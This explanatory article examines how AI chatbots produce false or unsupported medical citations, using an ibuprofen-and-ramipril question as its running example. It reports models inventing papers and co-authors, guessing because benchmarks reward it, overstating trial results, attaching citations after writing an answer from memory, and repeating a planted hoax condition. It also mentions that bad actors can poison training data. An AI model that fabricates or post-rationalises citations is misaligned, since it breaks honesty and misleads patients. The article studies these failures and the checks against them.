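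Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause. A model may have far more internal numbers than there are papers, but those numbers also have to store everything else it has learned. Reference tests fit this explanation better than the theorem's floor. If appearing twice were enough, GPT-4.1 would not have needed about a thousand citations to learn a paper's co-authors. The smallest model from each developer also did worst in the test by Topaz and colleagues, as we would expect if capacity were the problem. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence that any model has to make up papers, though it is good evidence that base models will make up birthdays.

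The floor also does not apply to a model that is free to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate: it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Their theorem allows for that reply, but a calibrated model gives it only as often as its training text does, and people seldom write down that they don't know a stranger's birthday. Later training can make a model decline much more often, in which case it is no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense and the floor no longer holds. The remaining question is why later training has not gone further in this direction.

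### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and declining to answer scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

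They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Declining still scores zero. A guess now pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which simplifies to $p>t$. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is $0.9/0.1=9$ points. A model that is 80% sure of a reference can expect $0.8-0.2\times 9=-1$ point if it answers, so it does better to decline. At 95% it can expect $0.95-0.05\times 9=0.5$, so it should answer.

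The change can reverse a ranking. In a made-up example, two models each know 60 of the 100 references in a test. Model A declines to answer the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −260 |

Under the usual scoring, a developer would pick Model B, which sends patients 36 false references.

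The penalty can also represent a judgement about harm. A threshold of 0.9 suits a setting where a false reference does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. For a patient deciding about ibuprofen, a penalty of nine may be too low. Kalai and colleagues doubt that developers could agree on penalties that reflect real harm, because that harm differs between uses and users. They would rather every test had an openly stated threshold, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

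The arithmetic is not in doubt, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring shapes how models behave. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and do not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it invents less. They and others do show that permission to decline has little effect by itself. Kalai's team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for his birthday, requesting an answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave any uncertain detail blank, and 85 of its 100 references still contained an error. That prompt also forbade any explanation, which may have made the model less likely to decline outright.

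Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

### Familiar names inside a model

In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced part of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when it answers a question or declines to. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable idea, such as a sport or a person's name.

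One group of features, active by default whenever a user asks a question, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. If the question contains a familiar name, other features become active and suppress this group. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it had no information on. The researchers then switched on the features for familiar names while the model was processing the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

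The team found the same mechanism behind a false reference. When they asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, but the model had no paper of his to give, so it produced the most plausible title for a researcher in that field. When the team dampened the features for familiar names, the model eventually declined. It also declined, without this intervention, when they asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, Josh Batson.

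This suggests that a model can treat a familiar name as if it were a learned fact. "Ibuprofen" and "ramipril" are very familiar, so if drug names work the same way as people's names, a question about a trial that combined the two drugs could switch off the refusal even when the model hasn't learned of any such trial.

The evidence comes from a handful of questions put to one small model. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal strength to change an answer, and switching on the features for unknown names failed to make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan. They regard the mechanism as only part of the explanation.

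### Whether a model can detect its own inventions

If a model's internal activity differs between known and unknown facts, we might be able to catch an invented reference without looking it up. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this by questioning the model in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had GPT-4 and five older or smaller models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and used exact-match web searches to sort real titles from invented ones.

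Agrawal and colleagues asked models directly whether a paper existed. They also tested this indirectly by asking who wrote the paper in three separate conversations and comparing the answers. In one example, a model answered that a survey of "communication complexity" existed, but named different authors in each conversation. The models often gave inconsistent authors for invented papers and the right ones for real papers. The researchers concluded that models often contain enough information to avoid inventing a reference, and that the fault may lie in how they generate text.

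Later results make a weakness of this method clearer. Current models often invent the co-authors of real papers too, so a check that compares whole author lists could reject many genuine references. Comparing only first authors might work better. According to *CiteAudit*, existing tools that look up references in outside records also often struggle to catch invented references without rejecting real ones.

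Newer work examines the model's internal activity. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, its smallest computing units, are enough to predict whether an answer will be a hallucination. The researchers found these neurons using simple factual questions, but the same neurons also accurately predicted hallucinations in answers to questions about things that do not exist.

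Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, to tell correct details in references from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92. But a classifier trained on one detail, such as titles, scored close to chance on any other, such as authors, with results between 0.46 and 0.59. The model seems to have no single internal signal that a reference is false, so a detector would need a separate classifier for each detail.

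Chen and colleagues also tested whether switching off the neurons most closely linked to errors would reduce those errors. The share of correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, and the share of correct author lists rose from 17.5% to 23.7%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered both shares. Strengthening the title neurons fourfold cut the share of correct titles to 4.7%, which is good evidence that these neurons help cause the errors. Each result rests on only about 100 references. Even after the improvement, more than three-quarters of the author lists were wrong, as one would expect if the model had never learned most of the names.

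### What declining costs

A model that declines to answer more often will invent fewer references, but it may also withhold real ones. Theory suggests that some loss is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

So far, few models decline requests for references. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, and only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3% of the time, both with an explanation that they could not supply reliable details. Other Claude models rarely declined, so declining probably depends on how Anthropic trained each model rather than on what it can do.

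This table uses the results to estimate whether the habit raised the scores of two of the models. It shows points per 100 requests under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with one point for any real paper, even a misdescribed one.

| | Real | Invented | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.7 | 10.2 | 52.1 | 27.5 | −54.1 |
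| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 to 87 | 13.0 | under 3 | 71 to 74 | −33 to −30 |
| A model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 declined half of the requests, but gave only about three fewer invented references per 100 than Sonnet 4.5 and less than half as many real ones. Sonnet 4.5 scores higher at both penalties. Declining helps only when a model declines requests it would otherwise get wrong, and there is little evidence in these figures that Opus 4.8 did so.

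The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 4.8. Most of the passages in the test had no real reference to recover, so declining was often sensible. Topaz and colleagues also did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, and some of Sonnet 4.5's extra references may have been irrelevant. But with a penalty of 9, all 26 models would have scored below zero. If a false reference is that harmful, a patient would have been better off with no references than with those from any of these models, at least when the models had no web search.

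A model can also hold back by giving fewer references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* gave models the same prompts, and two small GPT-5 models returned about 3,300 and 3,600 references, while eight other models returned between 5,400 and 9,100. The two GPT-5 models also had the lowest invention rates, at 11.4% and 23.3%. Other differences between the models could explain that, but Chen and colleagues found a similar effect within each model. All nine models they tested got a smaller share of titles right when asked for 15 references than when asked for five, and the first two references in a list were the most accurate. A researcher may need all 15, but a patient asking whether ibuprofen is safe with their tablets seldom needs more than one or two.

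## Whether a real source supports the claim

A reference can be correct in every detail and still cite a real work that doesn't support the claim. Even careful readers who compare the work with the claim sometimes disagree about whether it supports it.

### Four degrees of support

A source fully supports a statement if it makes the same claim in full, about the same drug, dose and kind of patient, and with at least as much confidence. It partially supports the statement if it supports only part of it or a weaker version. It provides no support if it contains no evidence for or against the statement. It contradicts the statement if it contains evidence that the statement is false.

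*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar five-point scale, from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong contradiction. A source that doesn't settle the matter scores 0.

The NHS page on ibuprofen for adults, with its 10-day limit on tablets and its warning about long use, can illustrate all four degrees.

| Statement (made up) that cites the NHS page | Degree of support |
|---|---|
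| "Don't take ibuprofen tablets for more than 10 days unless a doctor tells you to." | Full |
| "Taking ibuprofen for more than 10 days damages your kidneys." | Partial: the page describes a higher risk, not a certainty |
| "Naproxen tablets have the same 10-day limit." | Absent: the page is about a different drug |
| "You can take ibuprofen tablets for months without seeing a doctor." | Contradiction |

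Overstatement like that in the second row is hard to spot because the source supports a weaker version of the claim. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes drafts that versions of GPT and Gemini wrote for a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Both models tended to call modest treatment effects "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early trial results as standard care.

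### Near misses

Some sources cover a slightly different subject from the claim they are cited for. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), gives an example from GPT-4 with web search. The model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Because the source contains no dose for monophasic defibrillators, it does not support the recommendation, although the figure may still be right.

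The same rule applies to doses and patients, so a trial in adults does not support a statement about children. A source about a whole group does usually support a statement about a member of that group. For example, the British Heart Foundation's warning about NSAIDs covers ibuprofen, which is an NSAID. A finding about ibuprofen alone would not support a statement about all NSAIDs.

An abstract sometimes claims more than the paper's results support. Suppose an abstract concludes that a new tablet lowers blood pressure, but the full results show a drop only in patients under 50. A chatbot that cites the paper for "this tablet lowers blood pressure" has partial support at best, because the results count for more than the abstract. Many patients will be unable to tell, because the abstract is often the only part they can read for free.

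Other statements draw on more than one source. Jin and colleagues discuss a claim that four treatments relieve post-traumatic stress disorder, whose source covers only two of them. Their checker classified this as partial agreement, while the human labellers marked it neutral. Partial agreement seems the better label, and a second source on the other two treatments would complete the support.

But combining sources can produce a claim that none of them contains. A chatbot might cite the Scottish dental guidance and the NHS page on ibuprofen to support the claim that "people on blood pressure tablets can safely take 1,200 mg a day for 10 days". The dose comes from the dental guidance and the time limit from the NHS page, but neither contains the whole claim. Two sources jointly support a statement only if each part appears in one of them and joining the parts adds nothing.

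### Measuring a whole answer

Researchers usually report citation recall, the share of statements that the citations support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. This made-up answer to the ibuprofen question has four statements and five citations.

| Statement | Cited source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell your doctor before you take ibuprofen with ramipril." | NHS page on ramipril | Full |
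| "Ibuprofen makes blood pressure medicines less effective." | British Heart Foundation page | Partial: the page mentions only some of these medicines |
| "Don't take the tablets for more than 10 days without medical advice." | NHS page on ibuprofen | Full |
| (the same statement) | An article on hay fever | Absent |
| "A short course is safe with ramipril." | NHS page on ramipril | Absent |

If partial support counts, the citations support three of the four statements and three of the five citations do their job:

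$$\text{recall}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{3}{5}=60\%$$

If only full support counts, the figures fall to 50% and 40%. Studies differ in how much support they require, so their support rates may not be comparable.

The two measures can also differ widely. An answer with ten statements and a single, accurate citation has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. Neither measure reflects how much harm an unsupported statement could cause. In the table, the one unsupported statement is also the one most likely to hurt the patient.

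A stricter measure is the share of answers in which every statement is supported. If each answer has eight statements, and each statement has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 43% of answers will be fully supported. For 90% of answers to be fully supported, each statement would need a 98.7% chance.

### SourceCheckup

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied both kinds of measure to seven models. They asked the models 800 common medical questions and used a program called SourceCheckup to split each answer into statements and compare these with the answer's sources, which produced 58,000 statement-source pairs.

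In the version Stanford HAI describes, a statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it. This is more lenient than checking each footnote against the sentence it is attached to, as a patient would.

Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. In an earlier round with five models and 1,200 questions, results for GPT-4 with web search were similar, while only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of these models, so the figures apply to chatbots of 2024 and early 2025.

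GPT-4o's unsupported statements seem to cluster in some of its answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with only three statements would be fully supported 34% of the time ($0.7^3$). More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless most answers were extremely short, some must have contained several unsupported statements.

In the earlier round, results depended heavily on where the questions came from. The team based them on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors questions. GPT-4 with web search fully supported only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, and did better on the other two kinds. The Reddit questions are closest to what patients type. Many have no clearly defined answer, and a chatbot may need to combine several areas of medicine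 to respond.

GPT-4 judged whether each source supported its claim, so the results depend on how accurate those judgements are. Doctors reviewed hundreds of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but the comparison slightly favours GPT-4. A consensus reduces the effect of individual errors, so it is usually easier to agree with than one other doctor.

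### GPT-5 and later models

Jin and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, using 40 medical questions and seven instructions on how to cite. They mapped each citation to a PubMed record and had their own checker, Med-V1, compare the title and abstract with the claim. Of the claims whose citation led to a real record, these shares had neither full nor partial support:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
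|---|---|---|
| Five standard reference styles | 42.8% to 55.8% | 44.9% to 53.0% |
| PubMed number only | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DOI only | above 80% | 47.5% |

By this measure, GPT-5 was no better than its predecessor in the standard styles, and it wrote far more. In the Vancouver style, which numbers its references, GPT-5 averaged 36.3 claims per answer, and sources supported 8.3 of them. Human experts averaged 10.3 claims on the same questions.

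The results for PubMed numbers mostly reflect how poorly the models recalled those numbers. In one case GPT-5 made a claim about emollients (moisturisers for dry skin) but gave the number of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery. Errors like that suggest the models were citing from memory, so a chatbot with web search may do better.

The rates for the standard styles are probably too high as well. Jin and colleagues ran the same checker over 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it found full or partial support for 54.2% of them. The rule they applied to GPT-5 would count the other 45.8% as unsupported, which is about the same as GPT-5's rate. Guideline writers do misquote papers, but they are unlikely to do so in nearly half of their citations. More likely, the supporting sentence is often in the full paper, which the checker isn't given.

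*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies a stricter standard, requiring each factual claim in an answer to a clinical question to have a citation and a word-for-word quotation that proves the claim without further context. This lets readers check a claim against one quoted sentence instead of a whole paper. Claude Haiku 4.5 met the standard only 24.9% of the time, largely because it altered the quotations. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often chose a passage too short to prove the claim. Failing this test is less serious than making an unsupported claim, since the full source may still contain the evidence.

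In a 2026 preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write 270 cardiology reviews with web search, and looked up all 8,050 references in PubMed. The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude and 29.6% for Gemini. Yesil Science's report on the preprint, *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026), warned that models now cite real papers for claims the papers do not contain, but the preprint did not measure this.

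In 77% of the faulty references, the PubMed number led to a different article, and only 0.6% were invented. So most of these references were misdescribed, and these figures don't measure how often the papers supported the reviews. Shin and colleagues also tested chain-of-verification, in which a language model works through a series of checking questions. On 270 expert-reviewed references, it caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. Automatic checks of whether a paper supports a claim are much less accurate, probably because matching a number to a title is easier than judging what a paper proves.

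### How an automatic support checker works

A software checker first splits the answer into separate statements and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It can also harm your kidneys" becomes "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys". The checker then pairs each statement with the source it cites and fetches the source's text. A language model reads each pair and judges whether the source supports the statement, sometimes with a short explanation. The checker then combines these verdicts into the measures above.

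In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the claim is that aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants more than another drug, epsilon-aminocaproic acid. In the source's comparison of the two, blood loss was lowest with epsilon-aminocaproic acid, so the verdict is −2, a strong contradiction.

The model that judges whether a source supports a claim can be a large general one, as in SourceCheckup, or a small one trained for the task, such as Med-V1, which can run cheaply on millions of statements. To create training data, Jin and colleagues sampled a million PubMed articles and had GPT-4o-mini write two claims for each, one the article would support and one it would refute. They then searched for other articles relevant to each claim, and three language models voted on whether each article supported the claim. They trained Med-V1 on 1.5 million of these examples.

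The two versions of Med-V1 averaged 72.8% and 73.2% on a benchmark of 14,274 pairs of claims and articles, where the possible verdicts were "support", "contradict" and "not enough information". Large models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. The small models behind Med-V1 scored about 51% before the extra training.

Med-V1's error rate was more than a quarter, but many of the errors were in the benchmark. Two reviewers checked 200 of Med-V1's supposed mistakes and judged about 70% of them to be acceptable verdicts or badly worded claims. If that share held across all the supposed mistakes, the true error rate would be closer to 8% or 9%. This estimate is rough, and it favours Med-V1 because the reviewers did not look for cases where Med-V1 and the benchmark were both wrong.

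People also find the task hard. Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 pairs on the five-point scale and then discussed their disagreements. Their first ratings matched the final consensus for 54, 57 and 69 pairs. With three categories (positive, neutral and negative), they matched it for 73 to 78 pairs. No checker can be much more accurate than the human judgements that researchers use to score it, and about a quarter of those judgements change after discussion.

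### Where checkers go wrong

Missing text is the most obvious cause of error. A checker that reads only abstracts will reject statements supported only in the body of the paper, and it may accept others that the full text undermines.

In about a fifth of the reviewed errors, Med-V1 described the evidence correctly but gave a verdict that didn't follow from it. A reader who sees the explanation can catch this kind of mistake, which is a good reason for a checker to show its explanation.

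False alarms become a serious problem when real errors are rare. In the guideline audit, Med-V1 flagged about 2,700 of the 57,000 citations, or 5%, as contradictions. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. One guideline, for example, reported that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit. If the sample is typical, roughly 900 of the flagged citations are real contradictions and 1,800 are not. Experts can sort through a list like that, but patients would soon learn to ignore warnings that were wrong two times out of three.

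### Citations attached after the fact

A chatbot sometimes writes a sentence from its training and then attaches a page that seems to fit, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Readers tend to assume that it read the cited page first. Post-rationalisation is built into some systems, which write the whole answer before they search for sources, but it also happens in systems that retrieve documents first.

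In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, and the document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. If a chatbot answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms this, the citation looks the same whether the model used the page or answered from its training alone.

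To tell the two apart, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a large model built to answer from documents, questions from a standard set based on Wikipedia. They then copied a few words from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another document and asked again. A model that cited documents for their meaning should have ignored the addition. When the researchers added the words to a relevant document that the model had not cited before, the model cited it 57% of the time. When they added the words to a random document, the model cited it 12% of the time.

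Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without planted words. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on questions based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search by rewarding correct answers were no more faithful in their citations.

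Wallat and colleagues' 57% covers only cases in which the model repeated its earlier statement. As a share of all cases, it would be 40% or less. That is still well above Khan and Bhuyan's rates, and differences in models and prompts may explain the remaining gap.

A planted phrase shows that a model chooses citations partly by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong citation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for memory more directly. They changed a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the changed number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had relied on memory.

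Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. Larger models in the same family tended to rely on memory more often, perhaps because they store more facts. Among the four models that cited regularly, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. The rates also depended on how implausible the false date was. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 4.6% when the date was moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it was moved by more than a century. None of the questions were specifically medical, and the largest model tested was much smaller than those behind today's main chatbots.

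The experiment also revealed a weakness in automatic checkers. When a model answered from memory, the altered passage contradicted its claim, so a support checker should have rejected the citation. Abbas and colleagues tried small classifiers that test whether one text implies another, and these did no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier even gave claims from memory a higher average support score than claims that matched the passage. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, but none of the cited passages contained the number in the claim. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers were not sensitive enough to numbers, which would be a serious fault in a checker for medicine doses. Larger checkers such as GPT-5 may do better, but Abbas and colleagues did not test them.

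### Whether the order matters to a patient

Once someone has checked that a page supports a claim, it hardly matters whether the chatbot found the page before or after writing the claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that a page that merely agrees with a claim cannot confirm it. That is a fair point about how the chatbot reached its answer, but the patient wants to know about ibuprofen, and if the NHS page contains the warning, the warning has the NHS's authority behind it.

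Whether a model answers before or after reading its sources matters more when nobody checks the citations. A model that already has an answer may cite the one retrieved page that agrees with it and ignore four that don't. It may also keep giving an answer after the advice has changed. Suppose the NHS cut its limit for ibuprofen tablets from 10 days to seven. A chatbot working from memory could still give 10 days and cite the updated page. A patient who opened the page would see the new limit, but a checker that is poor with numbers might pass the citation because the link works and the title is right.

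## What makes a source trustworthy, verified or approved

A chatbot can quote a real page accurately and still mislead a patient, because the page itself may be unreliable. Verifying a citation confirms that the source exists, is described correctly and supports the claim, but not that the source is reliable. People usually vouch for a source's reliability with a single word such as "trusted", which can refer to at least five different properties.

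### Five properties that people run together

A source is authentic if the named author wrote it and any study it describes took place. Its publisher is credible if it has a good record and checks what it publishes. The source is approved if a named body has accepted it for use, either by stated criteria or on its own authority. It is correct if the best evidence supports its statements. It is current if nobody has withdrawn or replaced it, and valid for the patient's country if it was written for the medicines, tests and services available there.

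Each property can hold when most of the others fail. In this table, the forum post and the shop's column are made up.

| Source | Authentic | Credible publisher | Approved | Correct | Current, and written for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign clinic's page selling stem cells as a treatment for autism | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The 1998 *Lancet* paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism | No: the lead author misreported how he chose the children | Yes | No | No | No: the journal retracted it in 2010 |
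| The page on vaccines and autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as changed in November 2025 | Yes | Disputed | Yes, as an official US source | No | No |
| A forum post by someone posing as an American pharmacist: "You can buy naproxen without a prescription" | No | No | No | Yes, in the US | No: in Britain most uses need a prescription |
| A British shop's advert disguised as a doctor's column, updated this week: "Take ibuprofen for months" | No | No | No | No | Yes |

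The properties of a source fail for different reasons, so they need different checks. Software can look up whether a journal has retracted a paper, but only someone who knows the medicine can judge whether an unretracted page is wrong. People often treat one property as evidence of another, which is usually reasonable. Credible publishers, for example, are correct more often than anonymous ones.

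### Who approves sources, by what criteria, and who pays

The National Academy of Medicine (NAM), an independent American body that advises on health, takes its principles for credible sources from *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, a 2021 paper by Kington and colleagues that YouTube sponsored. According to the paper, a credible source is science-based, meaning it keeps to the best evidence available at the time and follows proper standards for writing and reviewing. It is objective, so it takes steps to limit the influence of money and other interests. It is also transparent and accountable, and discloses its limitations, conflicts of interest and mistakes.

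These principles apply to organisations, not to individual pages. The NAM does not certify anyone against them, so each company that adopts them decides for itself which organisations qualify. Two companies could apply them in good faith and end up with different lists.

In Britain, the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a membership organisation for producers of health information, awards the PIF TICK mark after assessing how an applicant works. Its ten criteria include a documented production process, trained staff, up-to-date evidence, patient involvement and plain language. Applicants pay for the mark. Because PIF assesses the process, a page with the mark can still contain errors, although a producer that reviews its pages on schedule should find them sooner. Some of the criteria, such as whether a page is easy to navigate, have little to do with whether it is accurate.

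Microsoft uses the NAM's principles in Copilot Health, a separate health service within Copilot. According to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), the service's answers favour credible health organisations from 50 countries, and Microsoft's own clinical team checks each organisation against the principles. The announcement doesn't list the organisations, so a reader can't tell from it how strict the team was. It also mentions an international certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, but that covers how Microsoft manages its AI, not whether a health page is correct.

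According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, the service "prioritizes" the approved organisations, which would allow it to use others when the approved ones have no relevant information.

Copilot Health, which is open only to American adults with a Microsoft 365 subscription, shows ready-made "answer cards" by Harvard Health's experts as a separate source. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Microsoft would pay Harvard a licence fee for its health content. Harvard's material is probably better than most of what a search would find, but a company that has paid for content has a reason to show it. The NAM's principle of objectivity, which is meant to guard against that kind of influence, applies to sources but not to the companies that choose them.

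### America.gov and the limits of official approval

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that Google is the technology partner. The government promises answers "only from official government sources". Approval therefore depends entirely on who publishes a page, and no one has to review its medical content.

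This rule produced some good answers on the first day. President Trump had claimed in August that the country required 72 "jabs" for children. When Legum (2026) checked that claim in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, the America.gov chatbot contradicted it, explaining that the CDC issues guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines cover more diseases with fewer injections. Federal agencies have published many pages over the years, and a politician can't easily revise them all at once.

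The government can, however, decide which questions get an answer. Legum found that the chatbot gave official figures on grocery prices on the morning of the launch, refused to answer by the afternoon, and was taking such questions again by the evening. A day later, The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) said it avoided comment on past elections but corrected other claims by the president. None of these questions were about health, but a patient using an official chatbot could not tell that someone had switched off a topic.

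Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), published the day after the launch. The chatbot got some things right and others wrong. A set of 37 questions chosen by one doctor can't give a general error rate, but the wrong answers show that official sources don't guarantee accuracy.

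The chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs as health secretary, including the CDC. *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, August 2026) identified several false, misleading or baseless claims by Kennedy, some about autism and vaccination. These claims matter more because some of the agencies' pages have changed from what their scientists wrote.

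The clearest example is the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, which the agency rewrote in November 2025 to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link. Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts* reports that the page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk, with a note that the phrase remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. The rest of the page contradicted the heading.

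No study can rule out every possible link between vaccines and autism, and requiring that would make almost any statement of safety "not evidence-based". The evidence against a link is strong. A Danish study published in 2019 followed 657,461 children and found no higher rate of autism among those who had received the MMR vaccine. Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link by August 2026, when *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that the administration was nonetheless carrying out the president's order to change childhood vaccination.

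A chatbot could quote the rewritten page without any change by its developers, and it would pass every citation check. Putting a publisher on an approved list also approves whatever it publishes later, including edits by people who were not there when the list was made.

Doctors have reacted by withdrawing their own approval. Brown (2026) found in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC and some now write their own guidance. Parents without such a paediatrician may still see the agency's name as a guarantee. Similarly, KFF's *Rare or Unverified Outcomes Shape Vaccine Safety and Gender Care Debates* (2026) argues that official action can lend credibility to claims that go beyond the evidence. It discusses two other federal actions, one of them a memo on alleged deaths from COVID-19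 vaccines.

### Real documents that nobody should rely on

Without a list of approved sources, a chatbot has to tell good sources from bad ones by itself. The Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström tested this in 2024 by making up an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much screen time. She posted two fake preprints about it under an invented author's name. Anyone who read them would have found many clues that they were fake. In one, she thanked a colleague at the Starfleet Academy and stated in the text that the paper was made up.

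Within weeks, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition, according to a 2026 account of the experiment in *Nature*. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all did so at some point. Researchers then cited one of the preprints in a journal article, which the journal later retracted. Repeating the test today would prove little because a search for the name now brings up articles about the hoax.

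The preprints existed, and anyone could open them. A chatbot that cited them for the symptoms of bixonimania would have described them accurately. But they were not authentic, because neither the author nor the patients existed. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, warn that people with worse motives can exploit the same weakness by planting false claims on websites for models to absorb in training.

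Clinics that sell unproven treatments are a more ordinary danger. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes how researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Their 540 queries, made from five cities, returned 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments, about two per answer on average.

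| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The chatbots all had the same web to search, so the range suggests that much depends on how a developer selects and ranks search results, and that the worst performers could do far better. The figures count kinds of publisher and don't measure false statements. A chatbot might cite a clinic for an accurate definition of a stem cell. But a parent who follows the link lands on a sales page, and the study's lead author, Jeremy Snyder, says that many of these businesses make unsupported claims about all three conditions.

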